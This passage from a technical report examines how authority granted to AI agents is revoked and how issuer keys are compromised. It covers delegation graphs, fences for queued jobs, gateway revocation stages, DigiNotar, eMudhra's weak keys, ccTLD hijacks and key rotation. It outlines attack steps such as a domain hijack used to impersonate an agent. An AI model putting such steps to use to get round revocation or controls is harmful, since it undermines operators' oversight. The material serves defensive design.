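Suspension is useful because the evidence against an agent is often uncertain. A sudden rise in bookings may mean an attack or the start of the school holidays, and the company can suspend the agent first and then find out which. Suspension also gives people time to fix a problem. In Estonia, the holders of 760,000 identity cards with suspended certificates had about five months to replace them before the government revoked any that had not been replaced.

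Li and Feigenbaum recommended against suspension. If an issuer revokes a certificate permanently, an auditor needs only the revocation date to tell whether it was valid at any earlier time. If the issuer can suspend and restore it repeatedly, the auditor needs the whole history. This objection was stronger in 2001, because an operator can now easily log every change of state. Without that log, the airline and the travel company could dispute whether the agent was active when it bought Alice's ticket.

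### Revoking one delegation

Revoking the booking agent's certificate may not stop the agents it has passed its authority to. Cutting off every agent below it can also be wrong, because another agent may have authorised the same sub-agents. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes revoking a single delegation and working out exactly which agents lose authority as a result.

In the graph below, the travel company authorises a booking agent and a changes agent, which alters existing bookings. Each lets the same payment agent charge cards up to €400. The payment agent authorises a receipts agent. The company then revokes the delegation from the booking agent to the payment agent.

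```
              Travel company
             /              \
            v                v
    Booking agent      Changes agent
            \                /
     revoked X              /
              v            v
              Payment agent
                    |
                    v
              Receipts agent
```

The payment agent still has valid authority through the changes agent, so neither it nor the receipts agent should lose access. A system that cuts off everything below the revoked link would stop both, and customers could no longer pay to change their flights.

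VERA treats an agent as authorised if at least one unbroken path leads to it from the root, which here is the travel company. If *G* is the graph and *e* the revoked delegation, the agents that lose authority are

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

This is the set of agents that the root can reach before the revocation but not after it. In the example, the set is empty. If the company also revokes the link from the changes agent, the payment and receipts agents lose their last path from the root.

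Software could easily get the second case wrong. Neither revocation affects anyone on its own, so a program that handled them separately and combined the results would wrongly leave both agents active. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of two to four simultaneous revocations in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The program has to remove all the revoked links before recalculating.

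A different error can occur if an outside firm runs the receipts agent. Suppose the payment agent's only authority came from the booking agent. A revocation that covers only the travel company's systems would stop the payment agent but miss the receipts agent.

In VERA, the delegating agent's operator signs each delegation, and the receiving agent's operator signs a list of all the delegations its agent has accepted. A service can then check the result without contacting a central server. It sees a complete signed path for each agent that keeps its authority, and it checks the signed list for each agent that loses authority to make sure no valid delegation is missing.

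The researchers ran workflows built with LangGraph and replayed the recorded delegations. In 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid path, VERA kept the agent authorised every time, and the method that cuts off everything below the link never did. That result follows almost directly from the definitions. A more informative finding is that 31 of 47 workflow graphs from other developers' LangGraph projects contained an agent with more than one parent, which suggests that sharing is common.

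In a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the agents affected by a revocation took about 2 milliseconds, and verifying the signed evidence took about 460 milliseconds. A service needs to do this work only when it receives a revocation, not at every request.

VERA doesn't deliver revocations or handle permissions that need two approvals at once. Liu and colleagues estimate how many requests could still get through after a revocation by multiplying the request rate by the sum of the caching time and the delivery delay. At ten requests a second, with five minutes of caching and a 30-second delay, the estimate is 3,300 requests, excluding everything the agent did before anyone noticed a problem.

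### Jobs that outlive the token

Even if every affected agent loses its authority immediately, work it has already handed over may continue. Suppose the booking agent reserves a seat and puts a payment job in a queue. The travel company then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and shuts down its process. All three steps succeed, but the job is still in the queue, and another program later charges the card and issues the ticket.

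Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define a stronger goal, which they call *root-scoped quiescence*. It means that one particular source of authority can't cause any new protected action, such as a payment. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The issuer permanently retires the current version of the permission, so no one can create new authority under it.
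2. Every service where the old permission could still cause an action installs a *fence*, a rule that rejects any later attempt under that permission.
3. Each service reports its remaining jobs and gives a signed receipt for every relevant action that it accepted before the fence.
4. The services account individually for every job in transit between them. Otherwise, one could report an empty outgoing queue and another an empty incoming queue while a message was on its way.
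5. A verifier checks the reports and reaches one of three verdicts: *quiescent*, *not quiescent* if it finds live work, or *indeterminate* if evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns a missing report into a success.

When a permission is retired, shared work can continue if another current permission is enough to support it, but the system has to record the switch before the job proceeds. Otherwise, the payment agent could finish a job from the booking agent by citing an unrelated permission it got from the changes agent. If a job needs two permissions together, retiring either one ends the job.

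Zhu and Wang built a test version and ran 17 cases. In three kinds of case, a worker had already scheduled an action when the controller tried to stop it:

| What the controller did | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received an acknowledgement | 2 | Accepted |
| Also retired the permission at the issuer | 1 | Accepted |
| Also installed a fence at the service | 2 | Rejected |

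The fence was the deciding factor, and it kept working after the researchers restarted the system. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately altered records. But the test ran on a local system with simulated services, so it shows that the logic works, not that airlines and payment companies could adopt it.

The biggest practical obstacle is that every relevant service has to take part. If the airline can't report its unfinished jobs or install a fence, the correct verdict is indeterminate, perhaps permanently. A quiescent verdict also doesn't undo earlier actions, so if the airline issued the ticket a second before installing the fence, somebody still has to cancel it and refund Alice.

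### When is a revocation complete?

A large service may have many *gateways*, servers that each decide whether to let an agent's calls through. All of them have to learn about a revocation, and a message that it has arrived may come too early. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
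| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the credential and confirmed this |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set observation period |

The main experiment used eight gateways and two receivers, with four gateways assigned to each receiver. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent both receivers a revocation. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver had already acknowledged and stored the notice, so the revocation appeared to have succeeded at stage C3.

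Of the 225 calls that followed, 112 still got through, and each changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a separate set of machines. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call. About 50% of the calls got through because of how the researchers divided them between gateways, so the figure doesn't measure how often such failures happen in real systems.

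They also tested a live agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which chose each call after seeing the result of the last. They revoked its access after its first call in each of 20 runs with working delivery and 20 with the fault. When delivery worked, the agent made 31 further calls and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 further calls, all of which got through, and 145 of them changed something. The agent completed only 4 tasks in 60 runs, including runs without a revocation. A more capable agent might do more damage with the same access.

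The monitor marks a revocation as complete only when every listed gateway confirms that it is enforcing the revocation and separate records show that no forbidden action took effect. An earlier violation still counts even if the gateway confirms later. The monitor made no mistakes in eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating stage C3 as completion gave seven false positives, and using C4 gave five.

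The airline could run such a monitor on its own gateways, although Liu and colleagues found that storing confirmations from 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds. The travel company can't see inside the airline's systems, so it would rely on the airline to report the result. A proposed standard for revoking tokens includes an optional completion notice, but it covers the issuer's side and not the gateways where the agent's calls arrive.

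## What happens when an issuer is compromised

Revocation normally depends on an issuer that hasn't been compromised. If a thief gets control of a certificate authority (CA) instead of one agent's key, the thief can sign new certificates as fast as anyone revokes the old ones, and the airline's software will accept them. Self-issued keys avoid this danger, but only their owners can revoke them.

### One weak issuer among a hundred

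Nearly any CA on a browser's list can issue a certificate for any website, so the system is only as secure as its weakest CA. If a list has *n* CAs, and each has an independent chance *p* of suffering a compromise in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that *p*, the chance that a given CA is compromised in a year, is 0.1%. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is then about 1% with ten CAs and about 9.5% with 100. Over ten years, it rises to 63% for the list of 100. These figures assume that CAs fail independently, but real CAs share software and auditors, so several might fail together. The chance that somebody uses a compromised CA to impersonate the travel company is lower than the chance of a compromise, because attackers usually have more attractive targets.

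If each of the 100 CAs could certify only its own 1% of domains, the chance of a break-in at one or more of them would still be 9.5%. But the travel company would be exposed to only one CA, so its risk would fall to 0.1%.

Thefts of self-issued keys are more scattered. If each of a million operators had a 0.1% chance each year of having its key stolen, thieves would steal about 1,000 keys a year, and each theft would harm one operator and the services that trusted it. Operators probably protect their keys less well than CAs do, so the real number would be higher. But a company that uses a CA can also have its own key stolen, so a compromised CA is an additional risk.

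| What the attacker controls | Whom the attacker can impersonate | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The travel company's self-issued key | The travel company | Each service, separately |
| An ordinary public CA | The owner of any domain | The CA, and the makers of every browser and library that accepts it |
| A CA that may certify only travel.example | The travel company and its agents | The CA above it, or any service that stops accepting it |
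| The travel regulator's signing key | Invented licensed companies, and sometimes real ones | The trust registry, by removing the regulator's key |
| The trust registry | Any company, using credentials from false issuers | Each service that relies on the registry |
| A country's domain registry | The owner of any domain with that ending | The registry, followed by the CAs and browser makers |

### Name constraints and narrow registries

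A CA can limit the damage in advance by putting a *name constraint* in an intermediate certificate. The constraint lists the domains that the intermediate may certify, those it may not, or both. Suppose the travel company gets an intermediate for travel.example, so that it can issue certificates to its own agents. The airline's software then makes an extra check:

1. It reads the permitted and excluded domains in each intermediate certificate in the chain.
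2. It compares them with the name in the agent's certificate.
3. It rejects the certificate if the name falls outside a permitted list or inside an excluded one, even if every signature is valid.

A thief who stole the intermediate's key could certify any number of false agents under travel.example, but none under a competitor's domain.

Browser makers can also impose their own limits. In 2014, an Indian government CA issued unauthorised certificates for Google's domains, and Google responded by limiting Chrome's trust in the root above it to a short list of Indian domains.

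Name constraints suit companies that certify their own agents, but they are little use for a CA such as Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for any domain. SPIFFE has a similar restriction on names built in. The airline chooses which CA key to verify with according to the domain in the agent's name, so the travel company's CA can vouch only for names under its own domain.

A trust registry limits which kinds of claim a stolen key can forge, so a thief with the insurer's key could forge insurance policies but not travel licences. It can't limit the damage within a single kind of claim, though. If one regulator signs every travel licence in the country, its key is as valuable as a CA's to someone who wants to pose as a travel company.

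### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that all the major browsers accepted. It also issued certificates for the Dutch government, and had passed its audits. On 17 June 2011, hackers broke into its public web servers, which were running outdated software. Over the following weeks they reached the network that held its CA servers. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that these servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so one weak administrator password gave access to all of them.

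DigiNotar kept its signing keys in secure hardware, but the hackers could use the keys without stealing them, by making the hardware sign certificates through the CA's servers. An attacker who hijacks the booking agent can use its key in much the same way. On 10 July the hackers obtained a certificate covering google.com and its subdomains. Fox-IT eventually counted 531 false certificates, including some for Skype, Mozilla and the CIA.

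On 19 July, DigiNotar discovered certificates that were missing from its records. It revoked the ones it found and hired a security firm, but it didn't warn the browser makers, and it missed the Google certificate. From 4 August, somebody used that certificate to intercept connections to Google from Iran. DigiNotar's status server received requests about it from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all Iranian. The server reported any certificate as "good" unless DigiNotar had revoked it, and DigiNotar couldn't revoke a certificate it didn't know about. In September, DigiNotar changed the server to report any certificate missing from the company's records as revoked.

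An Iranian Gmail user exposed the attack in late August by asking on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome. Chrome came with a list of the keys that Google's sites could use, so it rejected the false certificate despite DigiNotar's valid signature. Other browsers had no such list and showed no warning.

Browser makers removed DigiNotar's roots within days. The Dutch government at first defended the certificates DigiNotar issued for it, but changed its mind on 3 September, after Fox-IT couldn't rule out that hackers had also reached the systems that issued them. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week to give the government time to replace certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

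The false Google certificate worked for 50 days. Certificate Transparency would now expose a certificate like that much sooner, but only if the software receiving it requires proof that it is in a public log.

### eMudhra's one-byte keys

Fifteen years later, the Indian CA eMudhra lost control of eight intermediate keys without anyone breaking in. Markovic (2026) explains in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that eMudhra created a batch of 24 intermediates on 30 April 2025. A faulty script also generated a second set of much weaker keys with labels similar to the proper ones', and eight of the weak keys ended up in published certificates. Six of these were for issuing website certificates and two for code-signing certificates. In May, Sectigo, a larger CA, also signed all eight, so software that trusted Sectigo's root would accept them even if it didn't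 list eMudhra.

The security researcher Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, shows how easily anyone could work out the private keys. They were elliptic-curve keys, in which the private key is a number *d* and the public key is

Q = d × G

Here *G* is a fixed point on a curve that everyone uses, and × means adding *G* to itself *d* times under the curve's rules. Computing *Q* from *d* is easy, but working backwards is infeasible if *d* is a random 384-bit number, because there are about 10¹¹⁵ possible values. But each of eMudhra's eight values was below 256, and one was 4. Helme's computer only had to calculate 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and 4 × G to find that one, comparing each result with the public key in the certificate. Helme recovered all eight keys on a laptop in less than a second.

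Ordinary certificate checks couldn't detect the fault, because 4 × G is a valid public key. But eMudhra had missed an earlier clue. Mozilla's incident record, *eMudhra*, links to a previous case in which eMudhra's revocation lists for some new intermediates had invalid signatures. According to Mozilla's record of that case, the lists weren't signed with the keys expected for those intermediates, as would happen if two sets of keys were mixed up.

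A researcher known as Wayne found the weak keys on 17 October 2026 while checking a shared database of CA certificates. To prove they were weak, Wayne signed a message with each key and sent the signed messages to the browser makers. Chrome and Firefox blocked the eight intermediate certificates the same day, and eMudhra revoked them the next day.

On 22 October eMudhra announced that it would stop issuing website certificates, blaming rising compliance costs and competition from free CAs (Otto 2026, *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*). Its shares had fallen 40% in two days. eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing, and Mozilla received reports that two Indian government websites no longer loaded. In November, iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more of the company's CAs had lost their certificates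 and that Microsoft was withdrawing its trust.

DigiNotar could date its break-in, but eMudhra can't, because anyone who looked at the certificates at any time over more than 17 months could have computed the keys without leaving a trace. The public logs contain no website certificates from these intermediates during that period, so attackers couldn't have fooled browsers that require logging. The incident page, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), says it is unknown whether anyone attacked other software. India's computer emergency team had seen no malicious use by 21 October. But the logs can't rule out misuse of the two code-signing intermediates, because CAs don't have to log code-signing certificates.

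### Libraries that kept accepting the keys

Browser users were safe within days, mostly without doing anything. Programs written in languages such as Python and Go check certificates with their own libraries, which needed updates.

| Software | Fix available | What its users had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Firefox | 17 October | Nothing |
| Apple devices | 19 October | Nothing |
| Microsoft platforms | 20 October | Nothing |
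| Python's certifi package | 19 October | Install the new version |
| curl's file of trusted CAs | 20 October | Replace the file |
| Node.js | By 22 October | Install the new version |
| Go | By 22 October | Install the new version and rebuild their programs |

Helme explains that, by default, most such software trusts a file of CA certificates on the computer, doesn't check for revocation, and doesn't require certificates to be in a public log. eMudhra's revocation therefore had no effect on it. The issuer published the revocation within a day, but a server that nobody updates could go on accepting the keys for years.

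This matters to the airline because its servers probably use these libraries whenever they check an agent's identity. The danger depends on how the agent identifies itself:

- **Client certificates.** The airline is safe if it accepts only a few private CAs that it has chosen for agents. If its developers instead told the library to accept every CA in the standard file, someone who knew that a key was 4 could have made a certificate in the travel company's name and tried to log in with it.
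- **Web Bot Auth.** The airline's server downloads the travel company's public keys over an encrypted connection. An attacker who could intercept that connection could use a forged website certificate to substitute their own keys.
- **Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) that use the web method.** The airline downloads the DID's document in the same way, so the same attack would work.

The last two attacks are harder because the attacker has to get between the airline and the travel company's website. The airline can reduce all three risks by deleting CAs it doesn't need. With five CAs instead of 100, the illustrative yearly chance of a compromise falls from 9.5% to 0.5%.

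Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) tracked what happened after the disclosure, and Antipov (2026) reports its results in *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам*. Cloudflare saw roughly 22,000 attempted connections using the weak keys over about a week. About two-thirds went to sites people had set up to test their own software, and most of the rest went to servers whose owners had apparently made their own certificates. Around 160 involved certificates with somebody else's domain name, one of which was dated less than an hour after Mozilla made the problem public. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had intercepted traffic, though a small targeted attack would be hard to spot.

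Cloudflare also tested visitors' software about 50 million times. Updated browsers mostly rejected the weak keys, but about 30–40% of the browser components built into Android apps accepted them. In traffic from large networks, the software accepted them in more than half of the tests. That sample contained an unusually large number of bots, so it is a poor guide to ordinary internet users but a better one to AI agents, which are also automated and often run on the same kinds of library. Antipov adds that the rate of repair slowed markedly after the first updates. Cloudflare began fixing its critical systems on 19 October and had finished all the high-priority ones by 30 October, with help from an AI tool that searched its code for other affected components. An airline with fewer security engineers would probably take longer.

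### Three hijacked country domains

A few weeks before the eMudhra disclosure, attackers got false certificates from CAs that had done nothing wrong. They took over the registries that record who controls each domain ending in .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) or .as (American Samoa). Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) explains that the attackers changed domain name system (DNS) records and used them to obtain certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. Let's Encrypt checks a domain from several places on the network, but this can't prevent such an attack because every check finds the same false record.

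CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that iTnews found 32 unauthorized certificates, issued between 22 and 27 September 2026, by comparing the public logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates. Most of the certificates in each country's attack were issued within about 90 minutes. The total may be higher, because this method finds only certificates that Chrome had already blocked.

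Certificate Transparency worked well after the attacks described in *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026). Google searched the logs, found other victims, blocked the false certificates for their domains in Chrome, and contacted the owners where it could. But it warned that it may have missed some domains and that its blocks don't reliably protect other software.

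Google recommends that domain owners publish a Certification Authority Authorization record, which lists the CAs that may issue certificates for a domain and can limit issuance to a specific customer account. The record is part of the DNS, so an attacker who controls the DNS can change it. CAs sometimes reuse an earlier domain check, so after the owner regains control, a strict record stops the attacker from using that check to get more certificates.

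For an agent whose keys are on its operator's domain, such a hijack could be worse than for a website. Suppose the travel company's domain ended in .gh and its agent used Web Bot Auth. The hijacker could do the following:

1. Direct the domain to the hijacker's own server.
2. Get a valid website certificate from an honest CA.
3. Publish a new public key at the address where the airline looks for the company's keys.
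4. Send signed booking requests in the company's name.

The airline would download the list, find a matching key and treat the hijacker as a customer with a hundred visits and €20,000 of monthly credit. The hijacker could easily spend that credit in ninety minutes. If the airline kept a copy of the list, it might also keep accepting the false key after the hijack ended. The false website certificate would appear in the logs, but Web Bot Auth doesn't require anyone to log the key lists, so the company might never learn which keys the hijacker had published.

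A plain self-issued key would be immune to a domain hijack because it doesn't depend on the DNS. A verifiable organisational credential from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) would also help if the airline required one for credit purchases, since controlling a domain wouldn't give the hijacker the company's other keys. But unlike the owner of a stolen key, the owner of a hijacked domain can recover it through the registry once the registry is working properly again.

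### A stolen regulator's key

A thief who controls a CA can attach a new public key to the travel company's name. The travel regulator's signing key is less useful for impersonation. The regulator uses it to sign licence credentials, which certify that a DID belongs to a licensed company, but the keys for that DID are in the DID's own document, which the regulator doesn't control. The thief could license a company that doesn't exist, but would have to take over the travel company's DID to use the travel company's account.

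This protection holds only if the airline recognises its customers by DID. If the airline identifies them by the company registration number in the licence, the thief can create a new DID and forge a licence that attaches the travel company's number to it.

A thief who controlled the trust registry would have more power. They could add a false regulator and use it to sign licences, or remove the real one and lock out the agents of every licensed company. A registry can reduce the risk by requiring several officials to sign each change, so that one stolen key isn't enough to alter it. The airline can also compare each new version of the registry with the last and have someone review unexpected changes before its software accepts them.

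Verifiable credentials and trust registries have no general equivalent of the web's certificate logs. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard doesn't require issuers to publish the credentials they sign. A DID on a shared ledger has a public history of its keys, and the European Union's lists record when providers gained or lost approval, but neither shows what an issuer has signed. The Agent Name Service is an exception because it logs agents.

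Status lists can't fill this gap, because a forged licence can refer to any position on the regulator's list where the bit is still 0, and the airline will conclude that nobody has revoked it. DigiNotar's status server failed in much the same way. If the thief chooses the position of a real company's licence, the regulator can't revoke the forgery through the list without also revoking the real one.

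An issuer could log a hash of each credential, mixed with a random number so that outsiders couldn't guess the contents. The airline would then reject any credential without a receipt from the log, and the regulator could look for entries that didn't match its own records. But only the regulator could make that comparison, and its own systems might be compromised. Public logs of web certificates work better because every domain owner can search for its own name. Regulators could log business licences under the company's name too, since whether a company has a licence is rarely secret. Mandates such as Alice's €400 limit are more private and far more numerous, so they are poor candidates for a public log.

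### Forgeries that pass every check

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, gives an unusually clear account of the time between a key's theft and its revocation. Under the protocol, an institution checks each action that an agent requests before carrying it out. Every institution has a root key, which it keeps in secure hardware and uses to sign its agents' permissions, its replies and its audit log. A registry links that key to the institution's name. If a thief gains the use of the key at one time and the registry revokes it later, then during the interval

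[T_compromise, T_revoke]

the thief can create permissions that no one can distinguish from real ones by checking them.

The audit log doesn't solve this. If *eₙ* is the latest event, its hash also covers the hash of the previous one:

hₙ = SHA-256(eₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. Changing an old event breaks every later link in the chain, but a thief with the root key can sign false events and add them to the end. A thief who can also alter the stored log can replace a whole stretch of it and sign the new version. Outsiders would notice only if they had kept an earlier hash.

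Once a service learns of the revocation, it rejects everything signed with the old key, including permissions signed before the theft. This is safer than Windows' treatment of signed programs because nobody has to date the theft correctly. But it also stops every honest agent that holds a permission signed with the old key until the company issues a new permission, and it can't undo completed actions, as Fernandez acknowledges.

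Suppose the travel company makes 200 genuine bookings a day, and a thief adds five a day for 30 days. The airline has 6,150 bookings with valid signatures, of which 150 are false. To find the false ones, the airline has to compare payment details, ask customers, or use the travel company's own database if the thief hasn't changed it. DigiNotar couldn't be sure it had found every false certificate, because the hackers had tampered with its logs. If the stolen key was weak from the start, like eMudhra's, every signature ever made with it is suspect.

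Revocation under the protocol also requires the registry's authority to be online and uncompromised, as in other certificate-based systems. But the protocol limits how far trust can spread. If the airline's authority recognises the travel company's authority, which recognises a third, the airline doesn't automatically accept the third, because each pair of authorities has to sign its own agreement. Sectigo's signatures, by contrast, made eMudhra's weak keys acceptable to software that had never listed eMudhra.

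## How an identity survives a change of key

If a thief copies the travel company's key, the company needs a new one. It also wants to keep its record with the airline and its €20,000 of monthly credit. The airline therefore needs evidence that the new key comes from the company. A signature made with the old key isn't enough, because the thief can make one too.

### Identifiers that can't change their key

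An identifier that is the hash of a public key changes whenever the key does. The same is true of did:key, the simplest type of DID, whose identifier contains the encoded public key instead of a hash. Software expands that key into a DID document, following the W3C Credentials Community Group specification, so did:key needs no registry. But without a registry there is nowhere to record a change, so the owner can't replace the key or mark it as unsafe.

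This matters little for a payment sub-agent that runs for a minute, but a great deal for a company that wants to build up a record. EBSI's *DID Method for Natural Persons*, from the European Commission's blockchain project, lets companies use did:key only if they need neither formal accreditation nor key rotation.

A company can replace the whole identifier and tell its contacts. DIDComm's *DID Rotation* describes this for a messaging protocol in which the old key signs a statement naming the new identifier. Carvalho (2025), working on a DID method that also embeds the key, proposed a similar pointer from the old identifier to the new one. This works well for a planned change. If the key is stolen, though, the company and the thief can each sign a statement naming a different successor, and the airline can't tell from the signatures which one is genuine.

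### A name or a document that outlasts the key

With a CA certificate, the identity is the domain name. The travel company generates a new key, proves again that it controls travel.example, and gets a new certificate. It doesn't need the old key, so it can recover even if it has lost every key. A company that publishes its DID document on its own website can similarly replace its key by editing the document. In both cases, someone who hijacks the domain can also replace the key.

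Changing an identity document on a ledger requires an authorized key. A thief who had such a key could replace the company's keys with their own, so the company should keep it away from its running agents. AgentDID allows this by providing a separate administrative key.

An issuer that changes its key must also deal with the credentials it signed with the old one. Suppose the travel regulator has signed 5,000 licences with its old key. If it removes the public key from its document, the airline can no longer verify any of them. For a routine change, the regulator can leave the old public key in place and destroy the private one. After a theft, it has to remove the public key and reissue all 5,000 licences.

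Some software doesn't support that last step. Nuts' *Key rotation procedure*, written for a Dutch network that exchanges medical data, advises organisations to add a new key every month if they issue many credentials and every year if they issue few. The software then signs with the newest key, but it can't remove old ones from the document. Adding keys on a schedule limits how much an organisation signs with each key, but it doesn't stop a thief who has one from using it.

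### KERI's hidden next key

*Key Event Receipt Infrastructure*, or KERI, lets the holder of a self-issued identity replace a stolen key without asking a CA or relying on a domain. The holder chooses the next key in advance and publishes only its hash. The method in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), called *pre-rotation*, works like this for the travel company:

1. The company generates two key pairs, A and B. It signs an opening entry with A that contains public key A and the hash of public key B. The identifier comes from this entry and never changes.
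2. The company uses A for everyday signatures and keeps B offline. Nobody outside the company has seen even B's public key.
3. A thief copies private key A and can now sign bookings in the company's name.
4. The thief tries to take over the identity by publishing an entry that replaces A with the thief's own key, X. The airline's software hashes X, finds that the result doesn't match the published hash, and rejects the entry.
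5. The company generates a third key pair, C. It publishes an entry that reveals public key B and contains the hash of public key C, and signs it with B.
6. The airline's software confirms that B matches the earlier hash and that the signature is valid. It now accepts B and rejects A, and the company keeps its identifier and its record.

If *h* is the hash in the latest entry and *K* is the key that a new entry reveals, the airline accepts the change only if

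H(K) = h

and the entry has a valid signature from *K*. The thief can't find a different key with the right hash, and stealing A doesn't help with finding B.

However, the thief can keep using A until the airline sees the new entry. The company can send the airline the entry directly, or rely on *witnesses*, servers that store the entries and sign receipts for them. If the airline checks the witnesses only once an hour, the thief may be able to keep using A for up to an hour.

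If the thief has also stolen B, they can publish a valid entry that reveals B and contains the hash of a key only they have. The thief then controls the identity, and the company can't get it back with its keys. In the 2019 design, a thief could do this with B alone, because the new key signs the change.

If the company notices the theft before the thief acts, it can protect itself by rotating its keys twice. It first reveals B and commits to C. The thief can now sign with B but can't make the next change. The company then immediately reveals C and commits to a fourth key, D, which makes both stolen keys useless. If the thief publishes a rival entry at about the same time, the entry the witnesses see first stands.

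The company can make such a theft harder by committing to several keys and storing them in different places. The example in the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Next Key Configuration Commitment* requires two signatures. But a company that loses the keys it has committed to can never rotate its keys again.

KERI protects the company from a careless CA or a hijacked domain, but unlike a CA's customer, a KERI user can't recover from losing all its keys. Trust over IP, an industry group that publishes the current KERI specification, is therefore only partly right to say that KERI fixes the "foundational flaw" of traditional key infrastructure, insecure key rotation.

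| Method | What stays the same | Who can authorise a new key | If the company loses all its keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | Nothing | Nobody | It needs a new identity |
| CA certificate | The domain name | A CA, after checking control of the domain | It repeats the domain check |
| DID on the company's website | The domain name | Whoever controls the website | It edits the document |
| DID on a ledger | The DID | Whoever holds an authorised key | It usually needs a new identity |
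| KERI | The identifier from the opening entry | Whoever holds the hidden next key | It needs a new identity |

GLEIF already relies on KERI for its signed company credentials. A company that loses its keys can still recover under GLEIF's system, because an issuer that has checked the company's legal identity can check it again and issue a new credential. The company would have a new identifier but the same registration number.

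### Who holds the keys on Bluesky

*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on identities that users control themselves, calls key recovery arguably the field's most critical unsolved problem. Bluesky, a social network with tens of millions of accounts, is an example of how people deal with it in practice. Most of its accounts use did:plc, a type of DID described in PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025).

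Each identity has one to five *rotation keys*, ranked by authority, and any of them can change the identity's record. The identifier is a shortened hash of the first signed entry, so it stays the same when the keys change. A central directory stores the entries and their times. If someone makes a change with a lower-ranked key, the holder of a higher-ranked key has 72 hours to cancel it.

Suppose the travel company keeps the top-ranked key in a safe and lets a hosting company hold the second. At 9 a.m. on Monday, a thief steals the hosting company's key and uses it to point the identity at the thief's server. The travel company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to cancel the change with the top-ranked key. If the thief steals the top-ranked key instead, the second key can't be used to cancel the change.

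The window is more forgiving than KERI, where a valid change is normally final. But it helps only owners who hold a key of their own. In Rob (2025), in *Rotation Key Census, December 2025*, a developer looked for such owners among 4.1 million recently active accounts:

| Kind of account | Accounts | Those whose users control their identity |
|---|---|---|
| On Bluesky's own servers | 4,093,781 | 157 |
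| On other servers with several users | 10,986 | 262 |
| On a server with one active user | 997 | 997, assuming the users run the servers |
| With a DID on their own domain | 73 | 73 |

In total, 1,489 accounts, or 0.036%, had what Rob calls strong control of their identity. The true number may be lower, because some users may have lost the keys they registered. The share was about one in 26,000 on Bluesky's servers and one in 42 on other shared servers. People who choose a smaller server probably know more about the technology, and Rob notes that some tools for moving accounts offer to add a personal key.

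Counting the directory's contents would give a very different impression. *A Blue Start* (2025) found 65.1 million identifiers in the directory in October 2025, but only 38.9 million were on working servers. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) later counted 66.9 million identifiers. *Risks of DID:PLC* (Agent IO, 2026), by a software developer, found 122 million different rotation keys in the directory, about thirty times the number of accounts in Rob's census. More than 17 million entries created identities on a server that doesn't exist.

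For nearly everyone else, Bluesky holds the rotation keys, and it seems to use the same two for all new users. As *Who Actually Owns Your ATProto Identity?* (2026) points out, whoever runs a user's server can also sign posts as that user. A user with a higher-ranked key can't prevent this but can move the identity elsewhere.

Companies that run agents have more at stake than people who post messages, and some employ security staff, so more of them would probably hold their own keys. But a small travel company might well let the platform that hosts its agent hold the key. Its identity would then be self-issued only in name, because the platform could replace the key whenever it liked.

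The directory's operator can't forge a change, because every change needs a signature from a rotation key. But according to Microcosm, a group that builds software for the network, the operator could leave out the latest entries or alter their times. Either could decide who keeps the identity in a dispute over a 72-hour deadline.

### When a ledger closes

A DID on a ledger can be replaced only while the ledger accepts changes. Sovrin, started in 2016, was the first blockchain built specifically for identity, and many independent organisations ran its servers. In February 2025, the Sovrin Foundation (2025) announced that its main ledger, MainNet, would probably close by the end of March. No new organisation had signed up in 2024 to write entries to it, and attempts to revive interest had failed. The state of Utah dissolved the foundation that May.

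The Sovrin Foundation (2026) describes MainNet as a read-only archive that anyone can still query. Trinsic, an identity company that grew out of Sovrin, runs the last servers and says that this keeps people's old credentials verifiable.

A read-only ledger is unsafe for an identity that is still in use. If the travel company had registered its DID on MainNet and a thief stole the key today, the company couldn't publish a new one. The archive would still list the stolen key as valid, and a service that looked it up would accept the thief's signatures. An issuer that kept its revocation records there couldn't add to them either. The archive is still useful for checking who signed an old document, but the airline shouldn't use it to log anyone in. Lookups also now depend on one company, which Sovrin's many operators were supposed to prevent.

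A domain fails differently. If the travel company closes and lets travel.example lapse, a stranger can buy the name, publish new keys and inherit the company's record. The airline can guard against this by cancelling the credit of any customer whose domain changes owner.

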